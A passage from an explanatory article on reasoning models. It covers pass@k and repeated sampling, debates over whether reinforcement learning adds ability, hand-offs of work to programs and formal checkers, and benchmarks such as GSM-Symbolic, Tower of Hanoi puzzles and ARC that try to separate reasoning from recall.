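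This advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words. A looped network given random numbers at each round could presumably use them in the same way, so the result doesn't show that estimating requires readable text.

Continuous thoughts, loops and recursive networks therefore replace the text but keep the sequential computation. They can shorten the sequence by doing more at each step, but they can't remove it. In the experiment with 64 moves, the network with four loops was right 0.8% of the time, no better than guessing among the 120 possible orders. Longer lists will need more loops. Only the models that learned to answer directly, such as the chess network and the GPT-2 that multiplies, avoid a long sequence. They work only where a few layers are enough and training has taught the model to use them.

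## Repeated sampling, search and external programs

Some substitutes for a reasoning model work without changing the network. One can run an ordinary model hundreds of times and keep a good answer, or have a conventional program do the part of the work that takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones. How well either method works depends largely on whether something other than the model can check the answers.

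### Counting successes in many attempts

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

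pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Blind guessing also does well with enough attempts. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a blind guesser has about a 23% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached a perfect score with 8,192 attempts, as blind guessing would have.

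A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to check the answers. Someone with 256 answers to an AIME problem still has to choose which one to submit. For a programming task, they can use test cases to choose. Without a checker, the common method is majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer. This works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time but the same wrong answer 5% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

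*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 10.0% with one attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 30.0% at least once, but a majority vote among the 16 was right on only 16.7%. The trained model solved 19.3% with one attempt. Sixteen samples from the base model can therefore beat one from the trained model if someone can check them, but not if a majority vote picks the answer.

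Agreement between samples can also be a less reliable sign of a correct answer when the model reasons. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found in four comparisons that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less well with reasoning on than off.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k became central to a dispute about how reasoning models get their scores. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught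 up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B during one training run. Omni-MATH is a collection of olympiad problems, and the scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
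|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some others. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. By contrast, training on a stronger model's chains raised the score at every *k*.

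To check whether the base models' correct answers to the hardest problems were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind them. At least one chain was sound for 24 of the 25 such GSM8K questions the base model had answered correctly, and for five of the six on AIME.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still think that guessing is the problem, so they count an attempt as a success only if both the chain and the answer are correct. They used another language model to check the chains. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on three other benchmarks. Wen and colleagues suggest that two of these were easy for the base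 model or already in its training data, and that the third covered subjects missing from the reinforcement learning.

They also explain why rewarding only the answers could improve the chains. If sound chains lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones, they receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common. Training can still reinforce a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer. In their training run, many of the right answers to easy questions still came from flawed chains, even when nearly all the answers were right.

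The judge in this study is a model with 8 billion parameters, and it sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same chain. Wen and colleagues therefore had it judge each chain several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. A more basic difficulty is that the new measure tests whether the reasoning is sound, which doesn't matter for every use. A chain that reaches the right number by luck is good enough for a user who needs only the number and can check it, but it is useless to someone who needs a proof.

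Others thought that the reinforcement learning in these experiments had been too short. In 2025 a project called ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, and its developers argued that this extended what the model could solve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested it on 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts each. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead of its starting model with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. The starting model overtook it somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. (That model had already learned to write long chains from R1's output, so this was not a test of reasoning against no reasoning.)

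Yang's study only partly supports Yue and colleagues. Many of the crossovers in published curves were too small to rule out chance. Of nine public models tested at ordinary token limits, only one narrowly showed a reliable crossover, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. The token limit alone could determine whether a crossover appeared. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained model DeepScaleR stayed ahead of its starting model, which hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, but the starting model overtook it when both had 32,000 tokens. Two larger models, with 7 billion parameters, showed no reliable loss at any *k* up to 128.

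When the loss is real, it comes from a small share of problems. Before ProRL's training, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that training made most hard problems easier, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model had solved, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. A few such problems hardly affect pass@1, but they determine which model scores higher at large *k*, where the starting model solves nearly every problem it can.

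### When training finds something new

Because R1's algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. This suggests a limit on what reinforcement learning can discover, but that limit depends on the compute budget.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a toy world where a key usually opens a chest, and a hammer opens it when the key stops working. They trained small models from scratch on millions of games, varying how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer in time. Across 400 runs of reinforcement learning, whether a model would learn to switch could be predicted from how many groups of attempts would include at least one that used the hammer and won. With about 35 such groups, a model had an even chance of learning to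 switch. When the switch was so rare that no run had learned it, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times the budget.

In real models, outside help can supply the missing successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain is due to the teacher, since training on a stronger model's reasoning chains also extended the range of problems that models could solve in tests by Yue and colleagues.

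Reinforcement learning seems more likely to add something when a task requires combining skills the model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that when a model had first learned the component skills, the version with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the starting version up to 512 attempts. When the starting version had instead memorised combined examples, it caught up within 32 attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives the clearest count, for a model that learned to write formal conditions that a program's output must meet. In 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the version with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed on only one that the starting model did solve.

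Results for models that use search tools support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. After training, the model could solve five questions it had not solved before, and could no longer solve one that it had. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not match it with more.

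No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model could never produce a solution. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so saying it "could already" produce a solution means little without stating the number of attempts allowed. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the model needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Within the numbers of attempts tested, Yue and colleagues seem to be right about where most of the gain in mathematics comes from, at least for small open models. Their stronger claim, that the base model limits what this training can achieve, doesn't fit the results on combined skills and formal conditions.

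### Substitutes for the training

Even where the base model catches up with the reasoning model through repeated sampling, it still writes out its reasoning in every attempt. The sampling therefore replaces the training that produces a reasoning model, but not the written reasoning.

The same is true of a more sophisticated sampling method. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, samples from a base model, without further training, in a way that favours whole chains to which the model gives a high probability. In effect, the method raises the probability of each complete text to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6 but splits evenly into six continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.1. A model that always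 picks the likelier first word takes the second route. With fourth powers, the first route gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second gets 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006, so the sampler takes the first about 98% of the time.

Nobody can list all possible chains, so the sampler approximates this. It writes part of a chain, rewrites it from a random point onward, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two versions. Karan and Du report that a single answer produced this way is about as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate.

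Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce that on harder problems. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. Their limit of 8,192 tokens may have hurt the results, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The rewriting is also slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times as fast with similar accuracy.

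Most of the trained model's advantage nevertheless comes from a small share of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%, so the trained model had learned where to put such words as well as to use them.

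*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), by Ma and colleagues, tests a prompt called "NoThinking" that makes a reasoning model skip its long deliberation and go straight to the solution. Where a program could check the answers, sampling many such solutions in parallel beat ordinary thinking, with a seventh of the waiting time and as little as a quarter of the tokens. On one set of olympiad problems without a checker, parallel sampling was more accurate than ordinary thinking and took a ninth of the time. Because the solutions can still contain worked steps, the result is good evidence that these tasks don't need very long chains of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that a model can solve them with no steps at all.

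Sampling truly direct answers would avoid written steps, but on a serial task it only moves the sequential work to the checker. A blind guess at the order of five cups after a series of even permutations is right 1 time in 60, so the chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right (pass@256) is nearly 99%. But identifying the right guess still requires following the cups. Repeated guessing helps far more with a Sudoku, because checking a finished grid takes only a few simple, independent comparisons.

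### Comparing methods at equal cost

Most of these studies compare models at the same number of attempts, but the number of tokens per attempt can differ between models. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B, the trained model solved 19.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt, and the base model needed four attempts to reach 20.8%. The trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248, so four base attempts used about twice as many tokens as one trained attempt.

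The ranking changes at larger budgets. The table compares each number of attempts by the trained model with twice as many by the base model, so that both generate about the same number of tokens.

| Trained model | Base model, similar number of tokens |
|---|---|
| 64 attempts: 51.9% | 128 attempts: 52.5% |
| 128 attempts: 57.1% | 256 attempts: 61.6% |

The two models don't draw level until they have 256 attempts each, but if they are given equal tokens instead, they are already level when the trained model has 64 attempts. These scores assume that someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts, so they don't show that sampling the base model works better when nobody can, as in an exam.

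Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model attends to all the earlier tokens when it generates each new one, so a single chain of 8,000 tokens takes more computation than four chains of 2,000. The four chains can also run at the same time, which shortens the wait. A fair comparison should count the computation used by discarded samples, the checker and any second model. The substitution experiment, for example, ran both models at every token. Each method should also get the same checker or voting rule, and a token limit high enough to finish its answers.

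The cost of training also matters, especially when the model will answer few questions. A company that answers a billion questions can spread the cost of reinforcement learning over all of them, while someone with one hard problem and a good checker may do better to sample an existing base model.

Studies that hold the number of tokens equal disagree about whether one long chain works better than several short ones. *L1* (2025) found that a vote among several chains almost always did worse than a single longer chain with the same total. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that the vote did better. The results probably differ because the chains were lengthened in different ways. *L1* used reinforcement learning to teach a model to work within a given length. The other study prompted models to wait and think again, which raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. A vote is therefore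 a good substitute for a chain extended by such prompts, but on this evidence not for a long chain that the model has learned to use.

### Giving the steps to a program

A conventional program can replace the calculations in a reasoning chain, as well as the training. The language model writes the program, and an interpreter runs it and does the calculations that the chain would otherwise contain. For the problem about the price of an orange, the model only has to write the two equations and call an algebra routine to solve them.

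The saving is greatest on long serial tasks. A model that tracked five cups through a million swaps by writing down each new order would need at least a million steps, and could make a mistake at any of them. A ten-line program for the same task is no longer for a million swaps than for four. The interpreter still performs the swaps in order, but the language model has to do almost none of that computation. The limit on direct answers doesn't apply here, because the interpreter can run for as long as the list requires.

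This works only if the model writes a correct program, which can then be reused on further cases without a language model. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) tested models that write code for an optimisation problem, and scored each program by how far its results fell short of the best found by a collection of solvers. With 64 attempts, a base model's programs were still about 28.7% short, compared with 5.0% after reinforcement learning. The best of all 191,699 different programs the base model had written was 24.0% short. About a fifth of those programs resembled simulated annealing, a standard method that tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on. The base model could evidently produce the outline of such a program but not a version that worked. Here, even extensive sampling with a checker did not replace the training.

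Programs already exist that can solve many kinds of problem. A planner takes a description of the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of each available action, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A constraint solver searches for an answer that satisfies a list of conditions, such as a valid timetable or a completed Sudoku. Given a correct description and enough time, many of these programs will find an answer if one exists. Time can be a serious limit, because the number of possible plans may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

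A language model is unnecessary when a problem already comes in a form that a conventional program can solve. This was true of Tong and colleagues' logic statements and of chess, where the networks learned from such programs.

Most questions people ask a reasoning model are not in that form. "Plan a weekend in Rome that my parents would enjoy" contains some conditions a program can check, such as a museum's opening hours, and others it can't. Subbarao Kambhampati proposed LLM-Modulo for such cases. A language model suggests a plan, and a set of outside checkers examines it. If the museum is closed on the chosen day, a checker reports the error, the report goes into the next prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every check or the loop reaches a set limit.

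This differs from plain repeated sampling because each attempt can use the faults found in the last one. Kambhampati regards language models as good at approximate retrieval and poor at checking their own work, and LLM-Modulo uses them only for what he thinks they do well. Any plan that passes the checkers meets all the conditions they cover, however the model produced it. But the model may never suggest an acceptable plan, and the loop is itself a sequence of dependent steps, spread over several prompts.

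Lean can act as the outside checker for mathematical proofs. A model can write many complete proofs and keep any that Lean accepts, which makes pass@k a measure of practical success. Alternatively, the model can propose one step at a time. Lean applies each step and returns what remains to be proved, and a search program decides which unfinished proof to extend. In both cases, a model that is usually wrong can still be useful because Lean rejects the failures.

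In all these systems, the language model mainly turns an informal problem into a formal one. It can also suggest promising moves, which matters when there are too many to try them all. Formalising is hard to replace because no program can fully check it. For example, a request for a function that sorts a list might be formalised as "each item in the output is at least as large as the one before". A function that always returns an empty list meets this condition, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

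*AuXSpec* suggests that models can improve a lot at this part of the work. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote acceptable conditions for 88.2% of the problems, more than its starting model did with 256 attempts. These scores again depend on a test of what counts as acceptable. For a new problem, a person may have to read the formal version and decide whether it is correct.

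## Benchmarks designed to separate reasoning from recall

A comparison between a reasoning model and a substitute means little if either has had access to the answers. Researchers have designed several kinds of test that each make some form of recall useless, but most also change something else about the task, so a model may score low for reasons unrelated to recall.

### Changing familiar problems

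In 2024 researchers at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates made from 100 of GSM8K's word problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), the templates let names, numbers and other details vary, and each includes a step-by-step solution procedure. A new version of the orange problem might have apples at 20 dollars for five and a buyer who pays with 100 dollars. A model that recalled the original answer, 6 dollars, would get the new version wrong.

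A model that had memorized the method would still solve a problem whose numbers had changed, so other tests change more than the numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists several of these tests. One inserts irrelevant sentences, and another, from 2024, reorders the premises, which lowered accuracy by over 30%.

Counterfactual tasks change the rules instead. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum of 27 and 62 is 100. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt the school method, but recalling the ordinary sum gives 89. In 2023 Wu and others found that GPT-4 was much better at ordinary addition than at addition in base 9. This suggests that its skill depended on training with base 10, though most people would also make more mistakes in base 9.

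Newer models handle altered problems better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic uses. When the text contained distractions, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Results are less consistent on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Open models did worst when the changes distorted the text or encoded it visually, and the accuracy of Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model fell to zero on such versions. Yet all the models handled substitutions of meaning relatively well, which should also have lowered their accuracy if they had been recalling stored solutions. The failures on distorted text suggest that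 the models had trouble reading the problems more than that they could not solve them.

Changing a problem can also make it harder. Some versions of GSM-Symbolic add a clause or two that lengthens the solution, so we would expect lower scores even from a model that had memorised nothing. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists olympiad problems on which leading models lost accuracy after a change such as new names or irrelevant information. Because these problems were selected for the lost accuracy, they show that such failures still happen, but not how common they are. One of the changes makes the problem unanswerable, which is unusually informative because a model that recites the familiar solution will give an answer where none exists.

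*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tests code as a substitute for written reasoning steps on the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic. A method in which the model writes a program was the least robust. The model could already do the arithmetic reliably in words, so running the program in an interpreter added little. When the model translated a problem into code incorrectly, the interpreter ran the faulty program as written, whereas a model working in words could still correct the mistake.

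### Puzzles that can grow

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) first compared models with and without thinking on math problems, giving both the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, the two did about equally well when they had many attempts. Thinking helped more on the 2024 AIME, and more still on the 2025 AIME. But people had scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower. Thinking might therefore help more on the 2025 exam because that exam is harder for models, or because fewer of its answers were in their training data.

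To control difficulty directly, Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 moves (255 for 8 disks) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves (24 for *N* = 4) |
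| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did at least as well as thinking models. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but beyond some size both kinds of model scored zero. As puzzles got harder, the thinking models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point where their scores fell to zero they wrote shorter ones, even though most were well below the token limit. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a similar result from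 New York University, where models following the rules of formal grammars used fewer steps on harder problems.

The models did no better on Hanoi or checkers when the prompt included the solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps as well as finding them.

Critics replied that the experiment measured something other than reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that evaluations should be able to "distinguish reasoning from typing". Hanoi solutions roughly double in length with each added disk. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens. The prompt also told the models to write the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, so writing the 12-disk list twice would exceed the token limit.

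This objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Apple removed those with more than 12 disks. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where a full list of moves takes only one or two thousand tokens more than a short answer. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40.

The models' apparent sudden loss of ability on longer puzzles may be the result of a small, constant error rate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it gets all 31 moves for five disks right 73% of the time, but all 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, which removes random slips. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

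A constant error rate doesn't fit Claude's results either. A rate high enough to cause a mistake by about move 40 would also cause errors in roughly half of the five-disk solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those almost perfectly. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles beyond output length made each move less reliable.

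The criticism of River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so no model could have passed. The current version of the study uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models already failed at three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a retest of two of the puzzles, models still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, but solved river crossings with over 100 pairs when given only solvable cases. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating these steps works for any number of pairs.

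Claude made about 100 correct moves in Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. They argue that River Crossing should be easier, because an 11-move solution has far fewer alternatives than a 255-move one. But someone who knows the Hanoi procedure doesn't have to search through alternatives, so the difference may reflect familiarity, the need for search, or both. The models could also have recalled solutions to small puzzles, since Hanoi solutions are easy to find online.

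The *Comment* also reported that models could solve Hanoi with 15 disks when asked for a function that produces the 32,767 moves instead of the list itself. Shojaee and colleagues replied by comparing their test to an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. Their reply is reasonable if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself. It is less relevant to whether other methods can replace a reasoning model on these puzzles, because a short program solves Hanoi perfectly.

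*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) concludes that chain length is not the main cause of failure when nothing else complicates the problem. Even a small model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on R1's output, was right 70% of the time on the longest chains of plain logical steps, though this figure is rough (the confidence interval ran from 48% to 86%).

Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the fault. That is plausible, given how much else has improved, but he gave no new scores on the four puzzles and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The collapse is well supported for the models of early 2025. A retest of current models would need solvable puzzles, enough tokens for several complete lists of moves, and separate scores for listing the moves and writing a program.

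### Training data under the experimenter's control

With a commercial model, outsiders rarely know which problems were in the training data. Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this at Arizona State University with strings of letters. (This Zhao is not the one who measured decorative steps, and the group is separate from Subbarao Kambhampati's.)

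The problems use two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested models on pairs of string operations. When the test used the same pairs as training, the models got every reasoning chain and answer right. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, shifting the string twice, which turns ABCD into BCDA and then CDAB. These models got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer only 0.01% of the time.

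When models were trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other, they got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. Both orders turn ABCD into OPQN, but the intermediate strings differ, so the models would produce this result if they kept performing the operations in the order they had learned. A benchmark that checked only answers would have given them a perfect score.

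Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or removing letters to get back to four. Models trained only on one-operation problems failed on problems with two operations. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" that works only on problems similar to the training data.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about reasoning. In two conditions, the test included an operation that never appeared in training, and a model trained from scratch has no other way to learn what that operation does. The test with a familiar operation in a new pair is fairer, but the training still contained only three pairs. Such training doesn't reward a model for learning the operations as separate parts that it can recombine. A model trained on most of the web is trained on many more combinations.

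The models also learned the missing pairs quickly. New examples making up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data were generally enough. Zhao and colleagues treat this as evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what the new pair required, since so few examples could hardly have taught them the answers to hundreds of thousands of strings.

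Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem about the error on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B* × √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Here *B* is the largest possible error, *n* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. A larger Δ raises the bound, but the theorem doesn't imply that the error will rise too. If there is no overlap, the right-hand side is at least 2*B*, so the bound doesn't limit the error, which can never exceed *B*. A method can still be accurate without overlap. For example, the addition method taught in school solves both eight-digit and nine-digit sums correctly, though the two sets of problems don't overlap.

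It is unclear whether the findings apply to large models. They held for models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same strings produced similar trends, so small model size probably doesn't explain them. But fine-tuning on a few patterns can teach a capable model to repeat those patterns, so these results don't show what the model would do if someone explained both operations in plain English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings lack the variety of natural language, and that they cannot measure how much a question differs from a commercial model's training data.

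Their example from a commercial model is also out of date. Google's Gemini correctly identified 1776 as a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question in 2025, GPT-5 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered it correctly. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can produce correct-looking reasoning chains without a general method, but it doesn't establish that broad training does the same.

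### New rules from a few examples

In 2019, François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each have their own rule. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. If the test puzzles are unpublished, the solver can't have memorised the answers. But it can still reach the right grid by a rule that the designers did not intend.

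Melanie Mitchell's group checked for this by asking models to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 480 tasks of ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark in the style of ARC, built around concepts such as "inside and outside". o3 got 77% right with moderate reasoning effort when given the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures.

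In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the intended answer was the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the least common colours and took the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be correct.

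When the models could also run Python code, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The stated rules are reasonable evidence of how the models got their answers, because over 90% of the grids the researchers checked matched the rule the model gave. The comparison with people is less secure because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and people given tables of numbers might also have used number patterns.

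A model that uses an unintended rule may still have reasoned. Sorting shapes by size takes several steps, and it may explain the examples as well as the intended rule does. The test shows whether a model finds the concept that people would, which matters if it has to extend the rule to new cases as they would.

Scoring only the grids can also underestimate a model's ability. When o3 received the tasks as pictures and could run Python, only 29% of its grids were correct, but the rule it gave was the intended one for 40% of the tasks. It had found some rules that it could not apply accurately.

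Later studies from overlapping groups tested whether a model can use a rule more than once. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with three examples and ten test grids each. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. Solving all ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would do it only 1% of the time. Qwen therefore evidently had a dependable method for some tasks but not for others.

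In the same study, a network with 18 million parameters, trained from scratch on the three examples for each task, got 18% of the grids right. When trained on 24 examples per task, it got 77% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the tasks, better than any reasoning model in the study. The comparison was unequal because the reasoning models still had only three examples. But it suggests that the reasoning models contributed the ability to work from few examples, and that a small specialised network can replace them when more are available.

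In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to use each ARC rule in five ways: write it as a program, recognise pairs of grids that follow it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid. The models got 63% to 89% of ordinary test grids right, but succeeded at all five uses for only 21% to 58% of the rules. On 50 newly made puzzles, that share fell to between 1% and 8%.

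Some of that drop comes from requiring success on all five uses, since a solver that passed each of five independent tests 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time. The more telling result is that when a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another use wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the published puzzles. A model could therefore express the rule correctly in one conversation and still misapply it in another. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly at low reasoning effort. Nobody measured how people do on all five uses.

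Scores on the official ARC tests have changed very quickly. The 2025 figures in this table come from *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The later figures come from the foundation's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | mid-2025 | 60.8% | 6.5% | not yet released |
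| Claude Opus 4 | mid-2025 | 35.7% | 8.6% | not yet released |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that replaces grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. A stored solution is little use in a game the model has never seen.

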